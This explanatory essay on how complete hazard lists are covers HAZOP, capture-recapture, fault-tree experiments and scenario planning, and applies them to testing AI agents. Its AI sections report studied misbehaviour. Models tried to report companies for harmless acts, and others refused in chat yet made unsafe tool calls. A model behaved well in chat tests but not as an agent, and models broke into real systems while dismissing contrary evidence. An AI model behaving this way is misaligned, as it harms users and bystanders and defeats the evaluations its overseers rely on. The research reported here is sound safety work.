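The estimated totals come from *capture-recapture*, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose a biologist tags 100 fish, returns them to a lake, and later catches 50 fish, ten of which have tags. Since a fifth of the second catch is tagged, the 100 tagged fish are probably about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500 fish.

With hazards, one team's list serves as the tagged fish and the other team's list as the second catch. Let *N*₁ and *N*₂ be the lengths of the two lists, *N*₁₂ the number of hazards on both, and *N* the unknown total. If the teams work independently, Contractor 1 should find about the same share of all hazards as it found of Contractor 2's hazards:

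*N*₁ / *N* = *N*₁₂ / *N*₂, and therefore *N* = *N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂

At the end of the study, Contractor 1 had listed 40 hazards and Contractor 2 had listed 41, with 35 on both lists. Contractor 1 had therefore found 85% of Contractor 2's hazards, and Contractor 2 had found 87.5% of Contractor 1's. If Contractor 1's 40 hazards were also 85% of the total, there were 46.9 in all. The two lists together contained 46, so by this estimate only about one hazard was missing from both. At the midpoint, even excluding the features that were later dropped, Contractor 1 had found an estimated 67% of the hazards and Contractor 2 only 49%.

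The estimates are hard to reconcile, so the apparent rapid improvement may not be real. By the midpoint the contractors had listed 56 hazards, excluding those of the dropped features, which is more than the estimated total of 46.9 at the end. Design changes may have removed some hazards, and someone may have merged others into broader entries. Either change would improve the capture-recapture score even if the teams had found nothing new.

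### Why the overlap can mislead

The formula also underestimates the total when some hazards are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of the 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 50 hard ones. On average, each team finds 45 easy hazards and five hard ones. The lists share about 41 hazards, nearly all of them easy, so the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41 ≈ 61. The teams have found about 59 hazards between them, so the estimate implies that they missed about two instead of the actual 41.

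More generally, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the average probabilities that each team finds a hazard, and let *c* be the covariance between them, which is positive when both teams tend to find the same hazards. Then

estimated total ≈ true total × *p*₁*p*₂ / (*p*₁*p*₂ + *c*)

In the example, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both 0.5 and *c* is 0.16, so the estimate is 61% of the true total. If the teams had different specialties, such as electrical faults and toxic materials, *c* could be negative and the estimate too high.

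Caseley and colleagues acknowledge the problem of easy hazards. They also say they are more confident in the comparison because the teams had the same requirements, the same standard and similar staff. These similarities made the competition fairer, but they also made both teams more likely to overlook the same hazards. The final estimate of 46.9 is therefore better read as a minimum.

The auditors also had to decide which entries described the same hazard. One contractor wrote "exposure to excessive noise" and the other "high audible noise level". These entries are similar, but the second could also cover noise that reveals soldiers' position to an enemy. Elsewhere, one contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate manuals, while the other wrote only "human error". An auditor could count this as one match, three matches or none.

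Such decisions can change the result considerably. If the second auditor had rejected five of the 35 matches, the estimated total would have been 54.7, and each contractor's list would have covered about three-quarters of it. But some differences were plain omissions. One list had no entry for excessive vibration, and the other had none for inadequate ventilation.

The two contractors gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 hazards they both listed. In two cases, one contractor called the possible accident negligible and the other called it catastrophic. Many of the disagreements had good explanations, such as one design using more toxic materials. But a developer who decides what to test by severity could list a serious hazard, underrate it, and never test for it.

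### Checking a method against accidents

Jouko Suokas, a Finnish safety researcher, proposed three measures that separate questions a single "completeness" figure would mix together:

- *Reliability* is the share of all the hazards found in an experiment that one person or team found.
- *Coverage* is the share of those hazards that a method found, counting only the kinds of hazard it is meant to look for.
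- *Validity* is the share of the hazards in accident reports that the method found.

For his 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas had analysts study the same workplaces or plants independently, then compared their findings with those of other methods and with accident records. Caseley and colleagues report that HAZOP had 89% coverage and 71% validity in this work. HAZOP did better against other analysts' lists than against accidents, perhaps because analysts tend to overlook the same things. Accident reports are an imperfect standard too, since a plant may close before one of its hazards has hurt anyone.

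Reliability for hazards under HAZOP reached 100% in only one of three experiments, and it fell as low as 50% when Suokas included the events and lasting weaknesses that could lead to an accident. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. But experience seems to matter in some settings. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) compared 16 HAZOP records from similar Indonesian oil and gas facilities with the plants' diagrams. The number of existing safeguards included in the records varied significantly with the study leader's experience.

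### Hazards that appeared when the plant was built

Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, followed a Danish chemical plant from design to first runs. To learn how many of the plant's hazards they could find on paper, they applied several methods in turn, then recorded the hazards those methods had missed.

The team began with HAZOP. They then took each step of the operating procedure and asked what would happen if the operator did it too early, too late, to the wrong object, and so on. This led to more than 20 changes to the plant or its procedures. The team had missed some of these problems during HAZOP because they did not yet have the operating procedures. For example, they had not considered that a valve might still be open from the previous step. Finally, they spent 20 minutes on a checklist drawn from about 2,000 past accidents and found one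 more hazard.

Together, these methods found nearly all of the roughly 200 significant hazards identifiable from the diagrams. Only checks of the finished plant revealed about 20 others, so the work on paper was about 90% complete. One of the 20 was a drain that would have splashed the operator with hot water. The drawings did not show how close it was to another pipe.

The 90% figure assumes that Taylor and colleagues knew of every hazard by the time the plant started up. They published their results early in the plant's operating life and called them interim. Any hazard that emerged later would lower the figure.

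Taylor and colleagues also distinguish the share of hazards found from the share of risk found, measured by expected loss. The 90% is a share of the number of hazards, so the missing tenth could account for 1% of the expected loss or most of it, depending on which hazards it includes.

During the final checks, the team found that a single electronic failure could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation vessel and release boiling methanol, which is flammable and poisonous. They had identified the general problem months earlier, but the note was ambiguous and a partial fix had made the problem look solved. A count of listed hazards would have included this one even though the danger remained.

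An analysis can also be far less complete than Taylor's. In *Results Matter*, MacGregor compared HAZOP records from oil and gas facilities with the results of a different method. At one facility, the HAZOP team listed 58 distinct causes of trouble, compared with 93 from the other method. At another, the numbers were 67 and 119. The first team did not consider a loss of electrical power. It also found far fewer causes, relative to the other method, in the last two sections of the plant than in the first two, possibly because the team was tired or short of time.

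MacGregor favors the other method and personally drew up its lists. Many of the extra causes may also matter little. The HAZOP teams also found problems that MacGregor's lists lacked, and only people who worked at the site could have known about most of them. For example, a team at the gas facility listed forest fires and hailstorms.

### Why half of accidents may come as a surprise

Studies that start from accidents give lower figures than Taylor's. According to *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018), researchers who check after an incident whether an analysis had predicted it commonly find that the analysis had identified only about half of the important scenarios.

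In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected descriptions of 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from an accident database. Evaluators then judged which contributing factors HAZOP and three other methods would have identified if someone had applied them to the whole plant.

The overall figure was 55%, but it varied by type of factor, from 66% for physical equipment to 49% for human actions and 33% for management and the flow of information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators misjudging the actual state of the process were among the hardest factors to identify.

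The evaluators judged what an analysis would have found rather than reading the records of one. Since they already knew what had gone wrong, they may have overestimated what the methods would have predicted.

Real analyses have also missed causes of serious accidents. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009) examined accidents investigated by the US Chemical Safety Board. According to MacGregor's summary, it covered 21 major incidents in which 39 people died, and the most common shortcoming was that the earlier analysis had failed to identify a credible cause. Kaszniak attributes such failures to people misapplying the methods, while MacGregor attributes them partly to HAZOP itself.

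These results do not necessarily contradict Taylor's 90%, because accidents are a biased sample of hazards. Suppose a plant has 100 equally dangerous hazards, each of which would cause one accident over the plant's lifetime. Engineers list 90 of them, and their remedies prevent 81 of the 90 accidents these would have caused. The listed hazards cause nine accidents and the unlisted ones cause ten. An investigator who looked only at accidents would conclude that the engineers had missed about half of the hazards, although they had missed only a tenth.

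Whether a list is enough depends on the accidents that still happen after engineers have used it. As engineers get better at fixing listed hazards, unlisted ones cause a larger share of the remaining harm.

### Estimating how often something new will turn up

A developer with records of real use can also estimate how often a kind of event that has never appeared will occur. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, requires only the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once:

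probability that the next record is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (total records)

Suppose a test fleet records 10,000 driving scenarios, and engineers sort them into kinds, such as "a cyclist passes on the right". If exactly 25 kinds appear only once, the probability that the next scenario is a new kind is about 25/10,000, or 0.25%.

The reason is that exactly 25 of the 10,000 records are of a kind that appears in no other record. If the last record to arrive was equally likely to be any of the 10,000, the chance that it was of a new kind was 25 in 10,000. The chance for the next record should be about the same.

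The estimate can help engineers tell apart the two cars compared earlier, one with ten dangerous conditions and the other with 1,000. After about 100 dangerous events, almost none of the first car's conditions would have appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next event would involve a new condition is close to zero. About 90 of the second car's conditions would have appeared exactly once, so the chance is about 90/100, or 90%.

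As with capture-recapture, the result depends on how people sort the data. If engineers divide "a cyclist passes on the right" by weather, speed and type of bicycle, many more kinds of event will appear only once, and the estimate will rise. The estimate also predicts only how often new events will occur, not how harmful they will be.

The most important assumption of Good–Turing is that every record comes from the same fixed mixture of events. It can allow for a rare kind of vehicle that the fleet has not yet encountered, but not for electric scooters that arrive in the city next month. Records also need to be reasonably independent, but a single drive past a carnival may produce a dozen unusual scenarios at once.

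### What the rates imply for AI systems

None of these percentages transfers directly to AI, but there are reasons to expect lists of an AI model's hazards to be less complete. Chemical engineers can describe a plant as flows of mass and energy. According to Taylor and colleagues, HAZOP can in principle cover every disturbance within such a description. It misses what the description omits, such as a drain valve missing from the drawings or a residue that unexpectedly foams. Developers have no comparable description of how a large neural network turns a request into an action, so they cannot work through its parts in the same way.

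Many failures of AI agents also resemble the human and informational factors in Suokas and Pyy's study more than they resemble burst pipes. An agent may misread the state of a task or treat an old approval as current. If experienced analysts would have foreseen only a third to a half of such factors in chemical plants, a developer has little reason to expect to foresee 90% of them for an agent. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues more broadly that HAZOP and other older tools rely on assumptions about what causes accidents that are no longer complete, partly because of the role computers now play.

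A list of 50 hazards is missing about six if it is 90% complete, and about 41 if it is 55% complete.

AI developers do have some advantages over chemical engineers. They can run a model millions of times in simulation without endangering anyone, and so find many problems that a plant's designers would discover only after construction. The software around the model is also easier to analyze than the model itself. The company with the invoice agent can draw a diagram of who approves a payment, where the bank details come from and what happens after a delay. An analysis of that diagram might be about as complete as an analysis of a chemical plant.

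The company could also ask two teams to list the agent's hazards separately and measure the overlap. A small overlap would strongly suggest that each list was missing many hazards. A large overlap would be less informative, especially if both teams had used the same language model to draft their lists. The lists might then match on nearly every entry because of the shared starting point, and the capture-recapture estimate of missing hazards would be close to zero even if both teams had missed many.

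## Whether people notice what a list leaves out, and whether scenario planning helps

A list with gaps would be less dangerous if its readers could tell how much was missing, because they could then test more widely or hold back a release. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether people can do this, mostly by removing part of a list and asking people how much the rest leaves out.

### The car that won't start

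The best-known experiment is in Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (2012), a reprint of a 1978 paper. The three psychologists showed college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". They warned the students that the named branches probably didn't cover everything, and asked them to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

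Other students saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. For them, "all other problems" included the missing causes, so its share should have been larger by the total the first group gave those branches. The increase was much smaller, according to the figures in Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

| Group | Branches removed | "All other" on the full tree | Expected on the short tree | Actual |
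|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students gave most of the removed branches' share to the branches they could still see. When the starting system, ignition and mischief branches were removed, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start.

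The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same short tree. But only 29 mechanics took part. The expected figures also come from other people's guesses, not repair records, so the experiment shows that people's answers depended on the tree they saw, but not which answers were correct.

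A developer makes the same kind of judgment when estimating how much risk lies outside a list. Suppose tests suggest that listed conditions will cause the invoice agent to make 100 wrong payments a year. If the developer believes that 14% of all wrong payments will come from unlisted conditions, the expected total is 100/0.86, or about 116. If the true share is 46.8%, the total is 100/0.532, or about 188. The second experiment suggests a further danger, that a shorter list may make the whole system look safer.

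Experience helps people spot omissions only if it includes finding out what actually went wrong. Strigini, in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (1996), points out that many safety arguments depend on a complete list of possible failures. An expert who judges a fault tree complete is probably relying on memories of similar trees and what they typically left out. A mechanic may see hundreds of cars that won't start and learn the cause each time, but the developers of a new kind of AI agent have few old lists to compare with later failures.

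### Why the missing part looks small

One explanation is *availability*, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People can readily think of particular ignition faults, but hardly any examples come to mind for "all other problems." In 1988, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo repeated the experiment with managers in the hospitality industry, who judged why a restaurant might fail. The managers also underestimated the "all other" category, but the error shrank when they came up with more causes before judging.

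Russo and Kolzow, in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), tested availability against two other explanations for why people underestimate the causes a fault tree omits. One was ambiguity. A corroded cable could count as a battery problem or a starting problem, so someone whose tree lacks a starting branch might reasonably put it under the battery. The other was credibility. People might assume that a competent author would have included every important cause. Availability was a broad source of error, ambiguity added to it when a cause could fit several branches, and credibility explained none of the underestimation.

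This last result suggests that reviewers of a safety list may underestimate missing conditions they can't think of, even after a warning that the list might be incomplete. Such a warning could be enough if the problem were misplaced trust in the list's author.

Asking reviewers to think of more causes doesn't always help either. In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who came up with more causes gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who came up with fewer. They found the longer task harder, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. In later experiments, people who knew little about the subject reacted this way, while people who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. Those who knew more also made smaller errors with a shortened tree, though they still didn't fully allow for what was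 missing. A developer would therefore do better to ask experienced accounts staff how the invoice agent could go wrong than to ask for 20 ideas from someone who has never processed an invoice.

The way an author divides a list can also change people's estimates. According to *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, people tend to start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. People who know the subject do this less, but even leading experts in decision analysis do it to some extent. This fits another result from the car experiment, where Fischhoff and colleagues made a branch seem more important by splitting it in two. If a list has six detailed entries about scanned invoices and one line for "everything else", that last line could look minor.

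This effect may be weaker than the early studies suggested. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four related experiments with 603 Americans to test whether people's estimates change when a question is reworded to suggest a different number of possibilities. For example, "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while "Will the hottest day be Sunday?" suggests seven. Most of the original results were replicated, but the effects were smaller, and some scenarios gave no consistent support.

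A pull toward equal shares also cannot fully explain the car experiment. An equal share on the four-branch tree is 25%. If students had believed that "all other problems" deserved 46.8% and then drifted toward equal shares, they would have answered somewhere between 25% and 46.8%. They answered 14%, so they must also have failed to think of many of the missing causes.

### Estimating what lies outside a search area

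Search-and-rescue planners regularly estimate the probability that the lost person is somewhere their plan leaves out. They divide the search area into segments and estimate the probability that the person is in each. They also reserve some probability for the "rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the area. According to Hill's *Cognition in the woods* (2012), the most common reason for failing to find someone in reasonable time is that the person had left the area and the planners were slow to extend the search.

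Hill gave 32 people with planning experience a map and a fictional report of a missing deer hunter. Half of them considered five segments of the search area one at a time, and their average estimate of the probability that the hunter was outside the area fell from 16% to 14%. The others considered five places where the hunter could have left the area, and their average estimate rose from 19% to 22%. More experienced planners were, if anything, more likely to change their minds in this way, though the difference could have been due to chance.

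These shifts are small, and nobody can say which estimates were more accurate, because the hunter was fictional. The planners were also inconsistent. Those in the second group put the total chance of the hunter being outside at 19%, but when they then judged each of the five exits separately, their estimates added up to 72% on average. If a developer asks experts for the probability of "an unlisted failure", the answer may depend mostly on how the question divides the possibilities.

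A low starting estimate can take a long time to correct. Suppose each search of the area has a 50% chance of finding a person who is there. Each failed search then doubles the odds that the person is somewhere else. If planners start with a 20% chance that the hunter is outside the area (odds of 1 to 4), two failed searches raise it to 50%. If they start with 5% (odds of 1 to 19), it takes five failed searches to raise it above 50%. Similarly, when engineers can't reproduce an agent's failure under any listed condition, the less probability they gave to unlisted conditions at the start, the longer they will keep retesting the list.

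Hill suggests that half the search planners begin by asking how they could be wrong while the other half work as usual. If everyone focused on places outside the search area, the team might leave the right area too soon, since searchers often miss a person the first time they pass.

Groups are somewhat better than individuals at thinking of neglected possibilities, and their method matters. Benbasat and Lim, in *Information Technology Support For Debiasing Group Judgments* (2000), asked 40 three-person teams to rate the importance of different parts of a secretary's job. Teams that used an electronic brainstorming system, which let everyone enter ideas anonymously and at the same time, paid more attention to parts that other teams tended to neglect. The teams were rating a list they already had, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have noticed a missing entry.

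### How scenario planning works

Scenario planning is a more elaborate way of asking "what if we're wrong?" A team chooses a few forces that could greatly change its situation and whose direction it can't predict. It combines different outcomes of those forces into contrasting futures, writes a short story about each, and checks how well its current plan would work in each one. The team doesn't have to decide which future is most likely.

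Suppose the company with the invoice agent chooses two forces: whether suppliers start using their own AI agents, and whether banks make payments instant and irreversible. Together, these give four possible futures.

| | Banks can still recall payments | Payments are final within seconds |
|---|---|---|
| **People send the invoices** | Much like today | One wrong payment may be gone for good |
| **Suppliers' AI agents send them** | Constant revisions, but time to correct mistakes | Constant revisions and no time to correct mistakes |

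The company plans to have a manager approve every invoice over $5,000. In the last future, a supplier's agent might revise one invoice 40 times in an afternoon, the manager might stop reading the changes, and the bank could not recover a wrong payment. The team can now add two attributes to its list, the number of revisions and how long a payment stays reversible. A HAZOP team working from a diagram of today's payment system could easily miss both, because neither change starts with a fault in the design.

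The most famous example is the scenario planning that Pierre Wack led at the oil company Shell, which he described in two *Harvard Business Review* articles in 1985. Wack thought the team's first scenarios were of little use, because they combined obvious uncertainties and gave managers nothing to act on. The planners then looked more closely at what the oil-producing countries wanted. Several were earning more than they could usefully spend, so they had a reason to leave oil in the ground.

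In 1972, Shell's planning team presented scenarios in which oil became scarce and its price rose sharply. After the Arab oil embargo of October 1973, prices roughly quadrupled within months. By Wack's account, Shell adapted faster than its rivals because its managers had already thought through such a future.

In this example, one of the scenarios resembled what happened, and managers had time to prepare for it. But the example comes from an insider's account of one company, and it became famous because the scenarios proved useful. Companies whose scenarios missed the important change had less reason to write about them.

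### What researchers have measured

Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) describes experiments in which the ranges people gave for uncertain quantities tended to widen after they had worked with scenarios. This is probably an improvement, since people's ranges are usually too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give ranges they are 98% sure of, the true value falls outside them 20% to 50% of the time, instead of 2%. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of including the true height, but none of the ranges included it.

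Schoemaker suggested that scenarios use one bias to counter another. People find detailed stories more believable than they should, which makes them take a neglected future seriously. The same bias could also make them too confident in the futures they have written. The search planners' 72% for the five exits may be an example of this.

Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001), in *Does Scenario Planning Affect Performance?*, compared companies that used scenario planning with companies that didn't, and found some association between using it and better financial results. They called their two studies exploratory, and the association could have other causes. For example, a well-run company with money to spare may be more likely to try scenario planning.

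*Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment, which can better separate the effect of the method from the kind of company that adopts it. Scenario planning improved ratings of decision quality and reduced *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains instead of losses. But a decision can seem well reasoned and still turn out badly, and a short exercise can't show how people's plans would have fared years later.

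These studies moderately support the claim that scenarios make people consider more possibilities and become less certain of their forecasts. They provide almost no evidence for a second claim, that one of the scenarios will match what happens. Schoemaker measured ranges, Phelps and colleagues measured business results, and Meissner and Wulf measured biases and decision quality. The second claim matters more for safety tests, because a team may become more open-minded after writing four scenarios and still have no test for the condition that causes a failure.

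The invoice table, for instance, may look complete because it covers every combination of its two forces, but it doesn't include a new law that requires companies to keep invoices in a different format. After reading four vivid stories, managers may also give too little weight to "none of these", much as the students did with "all other problems". A team can partly guard against this by imagining that the plan has failed for a reason outside all four stories, then trying to explain why. Hill cites several studies in which similar exercises reduced overconfidence.

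### Using language models to write the scenarios

Developers have used language models to generate tests for other models since at least 2022. Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool from October 2025, starts with a short instruction from a researcher. One model then plays the user and simulates any tools, and another scores the resulting conversation. Anthropic tried 111 such instructions on 14 models. In some conversations, models tried to report a company for plainly harmless acts, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. Anthropic's Bloom, from December 2025, starts with a description of a behavior and has a model invent many situations that might bring it out.

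Such tools make it easy to explore a condition once someone has named it. But a model could write a thousand stories about forged invoices without mentioning irreversible payments, so the number of stories is a poor measure of how much they cover.

A developer could check for this by repeating the car experiment on its own list. It could remove ten known hazards, give the shortened list to reviewers or a language model, and count how many they restore. If they restore only three, they are unlikely to be good at finding hazards that nobody has listed. Restoring nine would be less conclusive, because hazards that nobody has thought of are probably harder to find than the ten already known.

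## Whether good behavior in listed conditions carries over to unlisted ones

An incomplete list can still support a safety claim if good behavior carries over from listed conditions to unlisted ones. Suppose half of all invoice agents are careful and handle 99% of conditions correctly, while the other half are careless and handle 80%. Before any tests, the company should expect a new agent to mishandle 10.5% of conditions. If the agent then passes tests under 50 typical conditions, it is almost certainly careful, because a careless agent would pass all 50 only about once in 70,000 tries. The company can now expect it to mishandle about 1% of untested conditions. But if each condition calls for a separate skill, the 50 passes provide no evidence about the 51st condition, and the estimate stays at 10.5%.

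How the agent came to pass its tests also matters. If engineers patched each failure and retested until nothing failed, even a careless agent would end up with 50 passes. It therefore helps to ask separately whether test results predict behavior in other conditions, and whether improvements made for one condition help in others.

### Image classifiers

The classic evidence comes from models that name the object in a photograph. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 such models under 213 test conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as blur or simulated fog added to existing photographs, and others were natural, meaning unaltered photographs from a new source. One natural condition was ImageNetV2, a test set that researchers built by repeating the procedure used to create ImageNet, the standard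 collection of labeled photographs.

Test results carried over very well. Every ordinary model did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test, but its original score predicted its new one almost perfectly. To find out whether special training added anything, Taori and colleagues therefore measured *effective robustness*:

effective robustness = accuracy on the changed test − accuracy expected from the original score

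Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the original test usually score 68% on the new photographs. A specially trained model that scores 80% on the original test and 70% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of two percentage points.

By this measure, improvements rarely carried over. Many models were robust to synthetic changes, but this barely predicted their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as blur and fog, and −0.05 for tiny changes designed to fool the model (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). Some corruptions, such as altered brightness, were better predictors than others. Yet models trained on altered brightness were not much more robust to new sources of photographs, so a condition can be useful for testing models even if training on it helps little.

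Training on larger and more diverse collections was the only method that helped with several natural changes, and it did not help reliably. One model gained nothing from training on 300 times as many images. Taori and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, the smallest containing one in 32 of its images. Smaller subsets lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness, which suggests that more photographs of the same kind would not have helped.

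Wiles and colleagues compared training methods across more than 85,000 models and found that none was best everywhere. Even with that many models, they saw no way to tell in advance which method would suit a given dataset. Randomly changing the colors of training images was essential on some datasets of simple 3D shapes but hurt performance on images of cells. Results also depended on the task. On one dataset, every method handled unseen shapes perfectly when the task was to name the color, but not unseen colors when the task was to name the shape.

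### Several changes at once

In a later and more encouraging study, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that a method that helped with one shift tended to help with the others, even if its designers had only one in mind. They trained over 100,000 models, comparing 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets. They used the same three shifts as Wiles and colleagues, both separately and together: spurious correlations, rare values and missing values. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, although a spurious correlation hurt performance so much that adding another shift made almost no difference.

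Jeon and colleagues measured accuracy, while the earlier study measured effective robustness, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Jeon and colleagues' most successful approach, training on randomly altered copies of images, also raised accuracy when there was no shift, so some of the apparent transfer may come from models getting better at the task. Most of the shifts involved only three attributes per dataset. The study is therefore better evidence about transfer between listed conditions than about transfer to unlisted ones.

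In their own tests of models trained from scratch, adding altered copies raised average accuracy from 62% to 70% on the datasets where the researchers controlled the shifts, but lowered it from 54% to 51% on three real collections (wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue samples). When the models had first learned from ImageNet, altered copies raised accuracy on both kinds of data, by two and seven points respectively.

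### Forecasting a language model's rare failures

With language models, developers can try to predict the worst failures from milder ones. They give each test prompt a risk score for how close the model comes to failing, such as the probability that it will reveal a secret, put on a suitable scale. Let *S*(τ) be the share of prompts that score above τ. Among the highest scores, the following is often roughly true:

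log *S*(τ) ≈ *a*τ + *b*

Suppose one prompt in ten scores above 1, one in 100 above 2, and one in 1,000 above 3. If we extended this pattern, we would forecast that one in a million scores above 6. But if one prompt in 100,000 belongs to an unusual family that scores 9, that forecast is much too low. A test of 1,000 prompts would have only about a 1% chance of including a prompt from that family.

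Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried to make such forecasts more accurate by changing the model. They repeatedly divided training prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error. In their main language experiment, a small model was supposed to keep a password secret when given prompts meant to extract it. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not seen in training, and made the worst leaks far less likely.

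They then took the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others. Before training, this raised the squared error from 3.08 to 13.83, so good behavior on mild prompts poorly predicted behavior on harsher ones. Training with the same division reduced the error by a factor of 58.7, almost as much as without the shift (60.6).

That impressive recovery required samples of the harsher prompts, so the developer had in effect listed the deployment condition. Schwarzer and Niekum tested their models only on kinds of tasks that appeared in training, and the largest language model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They also prove that, in a large enough deployment, two sets of prompts can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases.

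Forecasts can fail even when the prompts come from the same source. For real user prompts marked as toxic, the researchers forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. Before any of this training, the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

### From chat to tools

Many safety tests describe a situation in text and check what the model writes, though the same model may later send payments or change records. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, point out that relying on such tests requires assuming that behavior carries over from one situation to another, and that it carries over when developers place the model in a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An agent often has to piece together information from emails and files that a test question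 states in one sentence, and the agent's actions change what it sees next.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested the second assumption on five openly available models. They wrote matching versions of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, some for plain chat and others for a model with tools, such as one for wiring money. They used fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as those with a false approval number. The last column below follows from the study's overall rates.

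| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat was some evidence of safety, since every model made fewer unsafe calls on requests it had refused. Llama's rate was about half as high for those requests, but Qwen's was only slightly lower. Command R's low rates are less reassuring because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

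The tool versions also asked for particular tools by name, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having tools. All five models are well behind the best available in late 2026. Still, *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found a similar gap in six models, which sometimes refused a request in words while carrying it out with a tool. This happened 219 times even when the instructions stressed safety.

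In the study by Gupta and colleagues, safety reminders reduced Gemma's rate of unsafe tool calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%. The researchers also looked for a cause inside the models and found that a signal associated with harmful requests and refusal was weaker in four of the five when tools were available. Restoring it prevented some unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

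Safety training in one setting can fail to produce good behavior in another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment in which researchers gave a badly behaved model standard chat-based safety training. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

### The same model in different scaffolds

An agent's behavior can also change from one scaffold to another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six leading models when called directly and when placed in three scaffolds, using tests of bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear). Average safety scores fell by 0.8 percentage points in two of the scaffolds. They fell by 7.3 points in the third, called map-reduce, which splits a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers.

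The models differed widely in ways the averages don't show. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on the sycophancy questions, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. A developer who had tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Some of this reflects how the tests worked. When the map-reduce software split up multiple-choice questions, it usually dropped the answer options, so the copies were answering open-ended questions. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most tests, partly because each format had its own scoring method. Even so, a developer who lists "runs inside another company's software" as one condition is grouping cases that can raise a model's score with cases that can lower it.

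A remedy that works for one model may not work for another either. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds, one of which included an instruction to help users check the model's answers. With that instruction, Claude Opus 4.7's score for helping users check its answers rose from 0.42 to 2 on a scale from 0 to 2, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. The study had 180 transcripts, so it could have missed a small effect on GPT-4o.

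Results for ability are just as uneven. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently the same models are ranked across different scaffolds. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, estimates ranged from 0.15 on a set of web-browsing tasks to 0.85 on a set of research-reproduction tasks, with wide uncertainty around both.

### Training in more varied situations

The most direct evidence that improvements can carry over to safety in new situations comes from Anthropic. After its models broke into real systems during security tests, the company studied *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is already doing. For example, a model trying to finish a hacking exercise may dismiss signs that its target is a real company.

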